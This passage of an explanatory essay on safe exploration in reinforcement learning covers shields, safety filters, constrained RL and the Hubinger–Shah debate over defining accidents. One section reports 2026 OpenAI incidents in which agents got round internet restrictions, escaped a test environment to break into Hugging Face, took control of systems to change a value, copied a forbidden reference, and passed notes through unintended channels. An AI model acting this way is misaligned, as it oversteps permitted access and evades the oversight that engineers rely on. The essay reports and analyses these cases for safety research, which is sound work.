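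The proof covers only environments that match the model. If the mains pressure rises and 3 litres a second flow in, the tank can overflow even though the shield has worked as designed. Later research keeps the basic idea but varies the kind of rule or model. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields that treat a learned policy as a black box and override it only to prevent a violation of the formal specification. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a framework that permits only actions that are provably safe under a mathematical model of the machine.

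### Learning a safety policy first

Engineers often lack a formal model but may have a simulator. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses one to train a safety policy solely to avoid mistakes. It then trains a second policy to reach goals, and the safety policy can take over from it.

The two test environments are a simulated cart that balances a pole and a simulated drone. A mistake means leaving a fixed range of positions or angles, which ends the episode. Doing nothing also leads to a mistake, and in some states it is too late to prevent one, so the system has to intervene early. At each step it estimates how long the safety policy would need to bring the machine back to a stable state, averaging over the worst 10% of outcomes. In the main setting for the cart, the safety policy takes over if the estimate exceeds 70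 steps, or if the cart or pole gets too close to its limits. It gives control back once the estimate for the goal-seeking action falls below 30 steps.

The cart made at most 27 mistakes in a run of 500,000 steps and the drone at most 7 in a million, and some runs had none. Both made far fewer mistakes than a standard method that ignored safety. But the cart reached only about 70% of its goals, against 98% for the standard method, in part because some goals lay close to the edge of the track and the safety policy kept the cart away from them. With both thresholds at 30, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few of its goals.

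The number of mistakes depended heavily on how well the safety policy had learned in the simulator. One policy gave three runs without a mistake, while another allowed more than 25 mistakes. In the cart runs with the main setting, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the system had detected the danger too late. These results weaken the premise that a named mistake can be blocked, because the researchers knew exactly which outcomes to avoid and their agent still did not always avoid them.

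### A filter that does not limit the final policy

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a good enough *safety filter* need not reduce the performance that the agent eventually reaches, even though the results for the cart suggest that safety reduces performance. A safety filter resembles a shield but works directly on the original states, such as exact positions and speeds, rather than on a simplified model with finitely many situations.

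Oh and colleagues define the safe set Ω* as the largest set of states within which some policy can keep the agent forever without a failure. A *perfect* filter leaves an action alone if it is certain to keep the agent inside Ω*, and replaces every other action with one that does. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Ω* is not empty, and it and the rest of the problem meet some technical conditions that make the probabilities well defined.
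- Every training episode starts inside Ω*.
- The environment's behaviour and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- A perfect filter exists, and it does not change either.

Under these conditions the agent never fails during training, whichever RL algorithm it uses. An algorithm that would converge in ordinary environments of this kind also converges with the filter. And if the learned policy comes within ε of the best possible result with the filter in place, then

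V(learned policy with filter) ≥ V(best safe policy) − ε

where V is the expected return from any starting state in Ω*. (Here ε is a margin of error, not the exploration rate.) The reason is fairly simple. A perfect filter never blocks a safe action, so the best safe policy remains available. It also turns every unsafe proposal into a safe action, so the agent cannot gain anything by making one. A filter that kept a car parked would be just as safe, but it would block the safe actions that the car needs.

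The researchers tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, which had to reach a goal between pillars in one task and follow a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action if the car could stop without a collision. This filter allowed no violations in five runs of each task. The other filter, which used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two comparison methods without a filter. With either filter, the final policies earned at least as much reward as those of the comparison methods.

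The zero is impressive, but the car is a favourable case because standing still is safe. For the drone or the pole-balancing cart, doing nothing ends in failure. The method that computes a perfect filter exactly also becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, while the test environments supply more than 40 measurements. On a real road, looking ahead works only as well as the model that predicts the car's movements. The theorem concerns the reward the agent can eventually reach, and does not limit how long the agent takes to get there or how much reward it loses on the way.

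### What the designer has to know beforehand

All of these methods require someone to know what to prevent. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of shielding, since a shield needs at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. They add that this requirement is unavoidable when safety depends on the state of the environment. Roderick and colleagues argue that without prior knowledge, nobody can guarantee that even the first step is safe.

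Roderick and colleagues' agent starts with a set of actions known to be safe, and it knows which actions are immediately dangerous. It still has to discover which harmless-looking actions lead to danger later. They compare it to a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The agent likewise learns about risky actions by trying safe ones that resemble them. But the designer has to specify how similar the actions are, and the comparison will be wrong if the designer overlooks a difference such as the wind between the buildings.

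Prior knowledge also has to support a strong enough safety guarantee. Roderick and colleagues warn that a high probability of safety at each step is not enough, because small risks add up over a long run, as the robot arm's did under ε-greedy exploration. They therefore require a high probability that the agent takes no dangerous action at any point in training, however long it lasts.

Every definition of safe exploration needs this outside knowledge, but an omission does more damage here. If the engineers of a robot arm forbid contact with workers but forget that the gripper can throw a part, they will record no violation when a thrown part hits someone. A human overseer could recognise the danger without having listed it. The Blocker could not be relied on to do so, because it learns only from what happened while the overseer was watching. In all three of Saunders and colleagues' games,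 the catastrophes occur near the start. If some had occurred only on later levels, a person would have had to watch until the agent reached them.

The requirement also explains why Shah limits his endorsement to the systems of his day. Engineers can list most of the ways a car might collide with something, but they are much less likely to list everything that could go wrong with a system that acts in many areas and can find strategies they have not thought of.

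### Harm short of an accident

Even a complete list of accidents leaves out harm that falls short of an accident. A simulated car that misses a pillar by a centimetre has the same perfect record as one that keeps well away. Oh and colleagues mention earlier reports of controllers that kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter repeatedly overrode them and the machine oscillated. On a real machine, this oscillation could cause considerable wear without a single violation, and Aray would count that wear as harm.

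Engineers can write a rule against some of this harm, as the three-second limit on the water valve shows. But that limit still permits 1,200 changes an hour, and the shield treats a valve that changes this often the same as one that changes twice a day. A thirty-second limit would lower the maximum to 120. The shield would then have to forbid opening the valve when the water level is above 39 litres, because thirty seconds of inflow could add 60, and the agent would have less freedom to save energy. The shield can enforce either limit, but the engineers have to decide how much wear the energy savings are worth.

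## The objection that an accident depends on whose view is taken

To rule out accidents, engineers need to know which failures are accidents. An accident is normally something that somebody did not intend, but with a machine-learning system it is not obvious whose intention counts. Hubinger raised this objection in his January 2020 post. He considered the points of view of the engineer, the trained model and the scoring rule used in training, and found none of them satisfactory. He then proposed a definition of safe exploration that does not use the word "accident".

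### The engineer, the model and the loss function

To an engineer outside the whole system, any failure she did not intend is an accident. Hubinger finds this definition simple enough, but it is far too broad. Most of the harm that worries AI safety researchers is unintended, whether it comes from a badly chosen reward or from conditions absent from training. If all of it counts as accidental, safe exploration covers most of AI safety.

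The objection is a fair criticism of the word "accident" on its own, but a definition can add a second condition. Amodei and colleagues also define accidents by what the designer had in mind, yet they distinguish safe exploration from four other accident problems. If safe exploration should prevent unintended harm *during learning*, it covers a robot arm that hits a worker in its first week of training but not one that fails a year after training ends. It still covers harm caused by a badly written reward, which Amodei and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

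From the trained model's point of view, an accident is a failure that the model did not intend or would not endorse afterwards. This definition only makes sense if the model has intentions. Hubinger thinks it applies only to a highly coherent *mesa-optimizer*, his term for a trained model that internally searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. A simple agent that picks the action with the highest estimated reward from a list of ten has no such objective. Shah, commenting on another of Hubinger's posts, argued that a model can learn rules of thumb that work well in new situations without any internal search, and that an observer can still infer a goal from its behaviour. By this weaker standard, many more systems can have accidents, but what the model intended then depends partly on the observer's interpretation.

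Hubinger considers the model's view the most sensible of the three, but he doubts that it describes a safety problem, because a model that keeps failing at what it is trying to do is just not very capable. Suppose a self-driving car is trying to stay on the road and skids because it has never driven on ice. The remedy is to make the car drive better, which its developers want anyway. Hubinger calls this a problem of *capability generalisation*, meaning whether a system's skill carries over to situations unlike those it was trained on.

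But a problem can concern both capability and safety. Car makers have commercial reasons to want better brakes, and brakes are still safety equipment. A project to build a capable driver succeeds if the car drives well in the end, however many cars it wrecked on the way, whereas safe exploration is concerned with preventing those wrecks.

The remaining option is to define an accident by the *loss function*, the formula that training is designed to minimise. In RL, engineers build it from the reward, so a low reward means a high loss. Hubinger suggests that a failure might be accidental if its loss is very high. But a model's loss may be high whenever it meets something unfamiliar, so every failure to generalise would count as an accident. He concludes that safe exploration would then just be the problem of generalisation.

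This doesn't quite follow, because some failures score badly for other reasons. Under ε-greedy exploration, a robot arm that has already learned which movement hits the table will still sometimes make that movement at random. If the reward penalises contact, each such movement scores badly even though the arm has nothing left to learn about the table. Fatal steps, which Hans and colleagues define as those whose reward falls below a set threshold, are also accidents in this sense, and the group could study them without solving generalisation as a whole.

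The loss function has a more serious weakness as a test for accidents, because it includes only what the designers put into it. The deaths that earned Saunders and colleagues' *Road Runner* agent extra points were accidents only from the researchers' point of view, not according to the loss function or, if the agent had intentions, from the agent's point of view.

### Improving across-episode exploration

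Hubinger concludes that the usual description of safe-exploration research is wrong, but not that the research is useless. He starts from the conflict between across-episode exploration and reward in the current episode. In his example, a car might crash to collect more data about crashes. He thinks current research tries to reduce this conflict, and he would define safe exploration as something like "improving across-episode exploration".

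One way to make this precise is to compare each episode with the same episode without exploration. Using J for average total reward and πₖ for the policy the agent follows in episode k, as before,

price of exploring in episode k = J(πₖ with exploration switched off) − J(πₖ)

Suppose the robot arm would place 60 parts per episode without exploring. Random movements cost it 6 parts and cause 10 contacts with the table, each with a penalty of 2. Its total reward falls to 60 − 6 − 20 = 34, so the price of exploring is 26. A method that avoids the contacts but still loses 6 parts lowers the price to 6. If the designer forgot to penalise contact, however, the price is 6 with either method, and the safer one looks no better. (This price is only part of regret, which also includes the reward an agent loses through ignorance when it isn't exploring.)

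The comparison also works only if someone can switch exploration off. This is easy with ε-greedy exploration, where setting ε to zero removes the random actions. Hubinger's 2019 post contrasts this with methods that encourage exploration through an extra term in the loss. One such method, random network distillation, encourages an agent to seek out states where it cannot yet predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated neural network. It set a record on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game where rewards are hard to find. But the agent ends up with a single policy that both explores and exploits, so nobody can simply remove the exploration to see how the agent behaves without it.

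Hubinger argues that this makes it much harder to keep learned exploration safe. If an ε-greedy agent is safe without its random actions, engineers only need an environment where random actions are safe on average, which he considers an ordinary engineering problem. But safety on average is a weak standard, because a helicopter may survive nearly all random movements and still crash on one.

Hubinger and Shah also disagreed over whether a policy could take up across-episode exploration on its own. Hubinger suggested in 2019 that it should, because an agent with a fixed goal should want training to make it better at pursuing that goal. Shah replied that this would not happen, at least where training consists of separate episodes, because deep RL algorithms optimise for reward within an episode. By January 2020, Hubinger said that designers have to encourage across-episode exploration explicitly,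 except that an agent aware of its own training process might explore in order to influence it.

### The arrow and the end of the maze

Hubinger's definition covers a problem that "accidental mistakes" leaves out. Exploration can help an agent get better at pursuing the goal it already has, which he calls *capability exploration*, or it can reveal that the goal is wrong, which he calls *objective exploration*.

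Hubinger's example is an agent trained to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. Engineers then put the agent in a larger maze and move the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, in which case its skill has not carried over. It might reach the end of the maze, as the engineers wanted. Or it might efficiently find the green arrow, because it had learned to look for that instead. Hubinger worries most about the last case, in which a competent agent pursues the wrong goal. He describes it using the framing from Mikulik's post *2-D Robustness* (2019), which separates how well an agent's capabilities hold up in new situations from how well its objective does.

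An agent that wants the arrow has good reason to explore the larger maze, since knowing the corridors will get it to the arrow sooner. But it has no reason to try the end of the maze to find out whether people would prefer that. To see why, suppose there are 100 large mazes, and in each one the agent has time to reach either the arrow or the end, but not both. Suppose also that the end is the right place, and only the right place gives a reward of 1.

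- An agent that is certain about the arrow expects to lose 1 by going anywhere else. If it never changes its mind, it goes to the arrow 100 times and earns 0.
- An agent that considers both places equally likely tries the arrow once, receives nothing, and goes to the end of the other 99 mazes. It earns 99.

The uncertain agent wastes at most one maze, while the certain agent could improve its map of the mazes indefinitely without earning anything. Hubinger thinks capability exploration would make matters worse, since it makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

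Langosco (2021) describes experiments that produced the same kind of failure. In one, an agent learned to reliably reach a coin that always lay at the end of a game level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran to the end of the level and often skipped the coin. It could play as well as before, but it had not learned the goal of collecting coins. In a version of Hubinger's maze, an agent trained to find a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

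These failures happened when the researchers tested trained agents, so they are not harm during exploration. But they show how a training environment can make two goals indistinguishable. If the coin is always at the end, running to the end and collecting the coin earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn which one matters, however much it explores those levels. The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often agents ignored it in the test.

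Shah thought that objective exploration needed no special theory. An agent could weigh the value of information about its goal just as it weighs information about a maze, provided it starts with a well-specified set of possible goals and a probability for each. Without those probabilities, he said, the agent has no proper way to weigh that information. He also said that people could supply the information directly, so the agent would not need to explore. Hubinger answered that it was unclear how to build an agent that values information in this way, how to verify that one had succeeded, and where the right probabilities would come from. In the example above, the uncertain agent does well only because the end of the maze was already in its set of possible goals.

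Objective exploration can also do harm. A robot arm learning whether its owners care more about speed or gentle handling might test this by moving fast beside a worker. Hubinger asked whether objective exploration needs limits too, and left the question open.

### Shah's request for a case that separates the definitions

Shah saw little difference between the new definition and the old one. Hubinger's phrase, making across-episode exploration "less detrimental to reward acquisition", also describes keeping an agent from making accidental mistakes. Shah guessed that Hubinger wanted exploration to become less harmful from the agent's point of view and not just from the engineer's. But none of the algorithms in the four papers Shah had cited, including the human overseer and the shield, improved exploration from the agent's point of view and not the engineer's, and neither did those in Safety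 Gym. He asked for an algorithm that did.

Hubinger replied that Shah had misread him. He had used "reward" to mean the reward function that the designers use in training, not a goal the agent might have formed. Shah then asked how improving across-episode exploration differs from preventing accidental mistakes, and asked for a situation that counts as one but not the other. Hubinger said he wasn't sure how to give one, because he doubted that "preventing the agent from making an accidental mistake" was a meaningful concept, or at least that it had a single definition.

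This does not answer the request for an example. Even though "accident" has several meanings, Hubinger could have chosen one and given an example, and Shah had already said he meant the engineer's. Hubinger needed only a case that an engineer would call an accident but that had nothing to do with across-episode exploration, or a case that involved such exploration but that an engineer would not call an accident.

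A method can also improve across-episode exploration without preventing any accidents. Suppose an agent is learning its way around a maze with no hazards. One exploration method sends it down the same corridors repeatedly, while another keeps track of where it has been and finds the exit in far fewer episodes. By Hubinger's definition, the second method is progress in safe exploration, even though no accident could have happened with either. That definition seems too broad, since any faster way of learning a harmless game would also qualify.

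In Saunders and colleagues' experiment with *Pong*, by contrast, the trained agent's remaining attempts at the forbidden move seem to have come mostly from forgetting, not from gathering information. An engineer would call them accidents, and better exploration might not have prevented them. Shah might not have accepted this example, because he counted remembering an earlier crash as better exploration. But if "exploration" includes remembering, the new definition also contains a vague term.

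The two definitions do overlap in the cases researchers have studied most, where agents hit things while trying out actions. Shah made a similar point in 2019, saying that Safety Gym counts constraint violations across all of training and so concerns across-episode exploration, judged by the designers' objective. Neither side would have to change any of those experiments to adopt the other's definition.

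### When the constraint is part of the objective

Hubinger also conceded that his definition depends on what counts as part of the objective. Many safe-exploration methods give the agent a reward and a separate constraint, such as a limit on contact with people. Hubinger said he would generally treat the constraint as part of the objective, written in a slightly different form. On that view, choosing the constraint is mostly the problem of telling the agent the right thing to do, known as *outer alignment*. It is a safe-exploration problem only to the extent that the constraint also limits across-episode exploration.

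Shah had described Safety Gym in much the same way. He thought its designers kept constraints separate from the reward because it is hard to decide how much reward a violation is worth, as combining them would require. He called the result an objective made of both rewards and constraints.

If the loss function determines what counts as an accident, an engineer can turn a successful movement into an accident by editing the objective. Suppose the robot arm places 60 parts in an episode and touches the worker's sleeve four times. If the objective is only +1 per part, the episode is a success. If the engineer adds a rule that the arm must never touch the worker, the same episode is a failure. Judging accidents by the loss function is therefore never wholly separate from judging them by what the engineer wants. The two judgments agree when she has written down everything she wants, and differ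 wherever she has left something out.

Learned exploration makes the distinction even less clear. If one term in the loss rewards novelty and others reward completed parts or penalise contact, the agent has to trade them off. Hubinger noted that every other term then acts as a check on exploration. A designer who raises the penalty for contact changes both what the agent is supposed to achieve and how it explores.

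### A training run that OpenAI stopped

The dispute was fairly abstract in 2020, but in September 2026 OpenAI stopped a training run over behaviour that can test all three views. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the details from the company's report. On 20 September, an agent in the run was looking for information about a person who had published a blog post. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. When its searches failed, it tried other ways to get an answer, including one that the system blocked, and eventually reached a public chatbot. It tested the chatbot by asking for the capital of France. After getting the right answer, it sent 18 more questions, 14 of which included clues from its task.

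The run should then have stopped automatically. Instead, staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

For the engineers, this was an accident, because they had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that their monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI classes behaviour that gets round restrictions as misalignment, which means that a system pursues something other than what its designers want.

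It was probably an accident by the standard of the loss function too. OpenAI said that its reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". But the episode as a whole might still have scored well if a correct answer made up for the penalty.

This hardly looks like an accident from the model's point of view. The agent changed its approach after each failure, tested the connection and then used it for the task. It may have misjudged what OpenAI would allow, but it was trying to contact an outside service. If only the model's unintended failures count as accidents, nothing went wrong here that safe exploration should fix. Few people would accept that conclusion, which supports Hubinger's doubt that the model's view identifies a safety problem.

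The incident is also a problem for his own definition. The agent was gathering information to finish its current task, so this was within-episode exploration. In Hubinger's terms it was capability exploration, because the agent was looking for a better way to reach the goal it had. Better across-episode exploration would not obviously have prevented it. The incident is therefore the kind of case Shah asked for, an accident from the engineer's point of view that falls outside the proposed replacement. It doesn't fit neatly into Shah's own division either, since the agent didn't slip and, as far as its actions show, didn't set out to deceive or hurt anyone.

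Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) calls the incident less severe than earlier ones, and the messages did little apparent damage. OpenAI could have treated it as ordinary trial and error, in which the agent tries something, receives a penalty and becomes less likely to do it again. Instead, the company said it would not resume training that model, even though the penalty was correct. It also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

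The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI said it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company first barred internet access and fixed previously unknown flaws, which it had found by having teams of agents try to escape. On 22 October, two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of agents' actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

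### Harm in an evaluation, habits from training

A more serious incident two months earlier does not count as exploration during learning. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in its technical report that this happened during internal cybersecurity evaluations. An evaluation measures what a model can do and does not train it, so the agents were not gathering experience that a training algorithm would use to improve them.

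OpenAI nevertheless responded with a two-week pause in RL training of its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that preliminary evidence about an upcoming model's hacking abilities also prompted the pause. On 18 August, the company's largest planned RL runs were still on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Another pause that summer arose from internal use of a model, outside both training and evaluation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff saw new kinds of failure while using a long-running model, suspended access to it, and later restored limited access with more monitoring. A definition of safe exploration that covers only learning would include the September incident and leave out the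 other two, though OpenAI responded to all three by stopping work with the models concerned.

When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found that agents had already learned related habits before the evaluation. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. It gained control of parts of the system it was not supposed to touch, changed the time and was also rewarded. In one of the runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the July intrusion, this kind of probing became more common as training went on.

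These episodes give the opposite result from September when judged by the loss function. OpenAI did not intend the behaviour, so its engineers would call it an accident, but the training signal rewarded it. An engineer who looked only for episodes with a low reward would have missed both. Both also happened during learning, so the goal of preventing unintended harm during learning would cover them, even though the worst damage came later, in an evaluation.

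Some agents also left notes for one another in a shared software service, which OpenAI had not intended either. What an agent learned in one run could then help an agent in another. Aray had doubted that the boundaries between episodes would last, and Hubinger offered a fallback that does not need them, which is to ask whether the training algorithm itself rewards the exploration. The notes fall outside his definition by that test, because OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of such improvised channels. A company worried about safe exploration would still want to know about them.

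The engineer's view handles these cases best, but it relies on engineers knowing what they intend. OpenAI says that finding hidden shortcuts is sometimes what it wants from a capable agent, which makes the boundary hard to draw during training. Different people may also draw it in different places. In an account of outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI describes a model that made part of its test environment reachable from the public internet while trying to complete its task. The UK's AI Security Institute considered this and similar actions unsanctioned because the task did not require them and they involved real outside accounts and services.

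Part of OpenAI's response is to make the score reflect more of what it intends. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes a plan to expand the use of graders that check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. When a task is broken or impossible, these graders reward an agent for saying so, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent whose interface cannot set the time would score higher by reporting the problem than by taking over the system. Hubinger would call most of this a change to the objective. It would also prevent some accidents during training, if the graders can distinguish broken tasks from hard ones.

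## Constraints that allow a limited amount of harm

In constrained RL, the designer decides which events count as unsafe and how many to accept. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained RL in 2019 as the standard formulation of safe exploration. Unlike zero-failure methods, constrained RL allows a limit above zero, so an agent can do some harm in training and still count as safe.

### Reward under a limit

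Researchers usually describe an RL task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost, the problem is

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) and J_c(π) are policy π's average reward and average cost per episode, and d is the designer's limit on average cost. A policy is *feasible* if its average cost is within that limit.

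Suppose a robot arm must keep to one of three speeds. At high speed, it places 60 parts per episode and bumps the table 40 times. At medium speed it places 50 parts with 20 bumps, and at low speed 45 parts with none. With d = 25, high speed is not feasible, and medium speed is the better of the other two. The 20 bumps do not count against medium speed, because the limit only determines which policies are feasible.

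### Averages, probabilities and single steps

An average shows little about how the harm is spread over episodes. To use illustrative numbers, a steady arm might bump the table 25 times in every 1,000-step episode, while an erratic arm bumps nothing in 39 episodes out of 40 but spends the whole of the fortieth jammed against the table. Both average 25 units of cost per episode. Ray and colleagues list other kinds of constraint, some of which distinguish between the two arms.

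| Constraint | Condition | Steady arm | Erratic arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Average cost per episode is at most 25 | Passes | Passes |
| Probability | Chance of a total of 100 or more is at most 1% | Passes | Fails, at 2.5% |
| Worst cases | Average cost in the worst 2.5% of episodes is at most 100 | Passes, at 25 | Fails, at 1,000 |
| Every step | Expected cost is 0 in every state | Fails | Fails |

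The first three conditions all permit harm. The probability constraint allows even 99 bumps in every episode, and it sets no ceiling on the rare episodes that go over 100. The every-step constraint rules out harm here only because its limit is zero. If the designer allowed an expected cost of 0.025 in every state, the arm could take a 2.5% risk of a bump at each of 1,000 steps, which again gives an expected 25 bumps per episode.

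A limit on expected total cost can be as strict as a ban on accidents. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost. Constrained RL therefore bans accidents when the limit d is set to 0, and whether it tolerates harm depends mainly on the limit the designer chooses.

Some researchers set the limit on violations at zero. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that aims to avoid violations throughout learning. The method uses knowledge of the robot's dynamics to redefine its actions, so that the robot can only move in directions that keep the constraints satisfied.

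### Why Ray and colleagues separate safety from reward

With a limit, the designer can specify the desired level of safety directly. The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step, but Ray and colleagues object that nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce that level. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The designer only finds out after training whether the penalty was right.

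OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be profitable. In constrained RL, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty does not account for safety during training, even if it leads to a safe final policy. This is true, but constrained RL has the same limitation. Its formula defines which policies are acceptable but, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, does not by itself specify how an algorithm can stay within the limit while it is still learning.

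They also appeal to safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from *hazards*, the circumstances that lead to harm. They see constraints as a natural way to express this, and they reject definitions of safety based only on the return, such as a minimum return or a limit on its variance, because these mix up how well the agent does its task with how safely it does it.

Critics reply that a designer who can get a reward function wrong can get a cost function wrong too, so constraints only move the problem from one function to the other. (Hubinger's view that a constraint is part of the objective leads to a similar worry.) Ray and colleagues answer that researchers can learn cost functions from human judgments, as they do reward functions. They also conjecture that agents will learn safety requirements more easily, and carry them over to new tasks more reliably, if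 the "don'ts" are separate from the "dos". A reward for assembling widgets may be useless for assembling anything else, whereas a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

This is a good reason to think constraints are useful, but it doesn't remove the critics' worry, since an agent with an incomplete cost function is still unsafe. The experiments don't test the conjecture either, because Safety Gym's designers wrote its cost functions by hand. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) claim in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the separation stops agents from earning high rewards through harmful behaviour, but that can only be true of harms that the cost function includes.

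### The claim that safety has a saturation point

Ray and colleagues also considered multi-objective RL, in which an agent balances several goals without a fixed limit on any of them. They preferred constraints because safety requirements generally have a "saturation point", after which further reductions in the measured quantity no longer make the system usefully safer. The limit d is meant to mark this point.

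This is convincing for some quantities. If a gripper cannot bruise a hand with a force below 50 newtons, reducing its force from 40 newtons to 20 prevents no bruises. But it is much less convincing for a count of harmful events. An arm that bruises a worker 10 times per episode is safer than one that does so 25 times, even if the constraint allows 25.

Binary costs make this problem easy to overlook. A designer who sets the cost to 1 whenever the force exceeds 50 newtons has already used the saturation point to decide which contacts matter. Allowing 25 such contacts per episode adds a second threshold, which the argument about force does not justify.

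Ray and colleagues' own scoring also favors agents that reduce costs below the limit. If two agents both respect the limit and earn the same return, the one with the lower cost over training ranks higher. They count all costs, not just those above the limit, because equal sums of costs typically mean equal amounts of risk. If that is right, going from 25 unsafe steps to 10 reduces the risk as much as going from 40 to 25.

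### How a limit becomes a price

The *Lagrangian method* is a common way to make an agent respect a limit. It puts a price λ (lambda) on each unit of cost and keeps adjusting the price during training. The agent changes its policy to increase

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

while the algorithm changes λ to reduce it, without letting λ fall below zero. In a simple version, the algorithm updates the price after each round of training:

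new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_c(π) − d))

where η (eta) is a small step size. The price rises when the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below.

Take a delivery car with two policies. Cautious driving earns a reward of 10 per episode at no cost, and fast driving earns 20 at a cost of 50. The limit is 25. If the car drives fast in a fraction p of its episodes, then

average reward = 10 + 10p

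average cost = 50p ≤ 25, so p ≤ 0.5

The car does best by driving fast in half of its episodes, which gives an average reward of 15. Each fast episode has a cost of twice the limit, but the average cost is exactly the limit of 25.

With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, a fast episode is worth 20 − 50λ and a cautious one is worth 10, so the two are equal when λ = 0.2. Below that value the car always drives fast, and above it the car never does. At exactly 0.2, every mix of fast and cautious episodes is worth the same, so the penalty does not favor an equal mix. A designer who wants an average cost of 25 therefore cannot reliably get it with any fixed penalty.

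An adjustable penalty can also fail to settle. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.0024, so that each fast round raises λ by 0.06. The car drives fast when λ is 0, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.18. At 0.24 it switches to cautious driving, which lowers λ to 0.18, so it drives fast again and keeps alternating. Over a long run the average cost approaches 25, but the final policy has a cost of either 50 or 0, depending on when training stops. A neural network would usually change its behaviour more gradually, but it can have the same problem. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that a good average over training does not guarantee a feasible final policy, and that a robot's users deploy a single policy rather than an average of many.

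Limits and fixed penalties also have different effects when the rewards change. If fast driving earned 40 instead of 20, a car with a fixed penalty weight of 0.2 would always drive fast, since each fast episode would be worth 40 − 10 = 30. With the limit, the car would still drive fast only half the time, and the penalty weight needed to keep it there would rise to 0.6. The advantage OpenAI has in mind is that, under a limit, a higher reward for fast driving does not lead to more collisions.

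Now suppose fast driving earned only 10.5. With a penalty of 0.2 per unit of cost, the car would never drive fast. With a limit of 25, it would still drive fast half the time, adding 25 units of cost for an extra reward of 0.25. And if fast driving had a cost of 20 per episode, the car would always drive fast, however little reward it gained, because the penalty falls to zero when harm stays below the limit.

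OpenAI says that in constrained RL "we don't have to pick trade-offs", because the designer picks an outcome and the algorithm finds the trade-off that achieves it. But the designer's limit still implies a trade-off, which in the original example is 0.2 units of reward per unit of harm. That rate may be reasonable if each unit is a scratch on the bumper, but if each unit is a bruised pedestrian, she might choose a different limit once she saw the rate. She could also combine the two methods, using a limit to cap the total harm and a small fixed penalty to discourage harm that gains almost no reward.

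### What Safety Gym accepts

Safety Gym has 18 environments with constraints. They combine three simulated robots (a simple one called Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo) with three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two levels of clutter. Depending on the environment, the robot has to avoid dangerous areas on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons or moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

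The cost of each step is either 0 or 1, so brushing a vase incurs the same cost as hitting a gremlin, and doing both in the same step incurs no more than doing one. Costs add up across steps, so a robot that sits in a dangerous area for 25 steps incurs 25 units of cost.

Ray and colleagues measure the return and cost of the final policy, and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps. They argue that the cost rate corresponds directly to safety, since a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened, and that it can be compared across runs of different lengths. They admit that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one.

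They set d = 25 in every constrained experiment, with episodes of 1,000 steps. For Point and Car, which trained for 10 million steps, this gives

accepted cost rate = 25 / 1,000 = 0.025

accepted unsafe steps = 0.025 × 10,000,000 = 250,000

Doggo trained for 100 million steps, so its allowance was 2.5 million. A run that used the whole allowance would still satisfy the constraint on average.

### What the algorithms achieved

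Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, and a Lagrangian version of each. They also tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates its penalty from scratch at every update. The table shows averages over all 18 environments, with three runs in each. They scaled every result so that unconstrained PPO scores 1.

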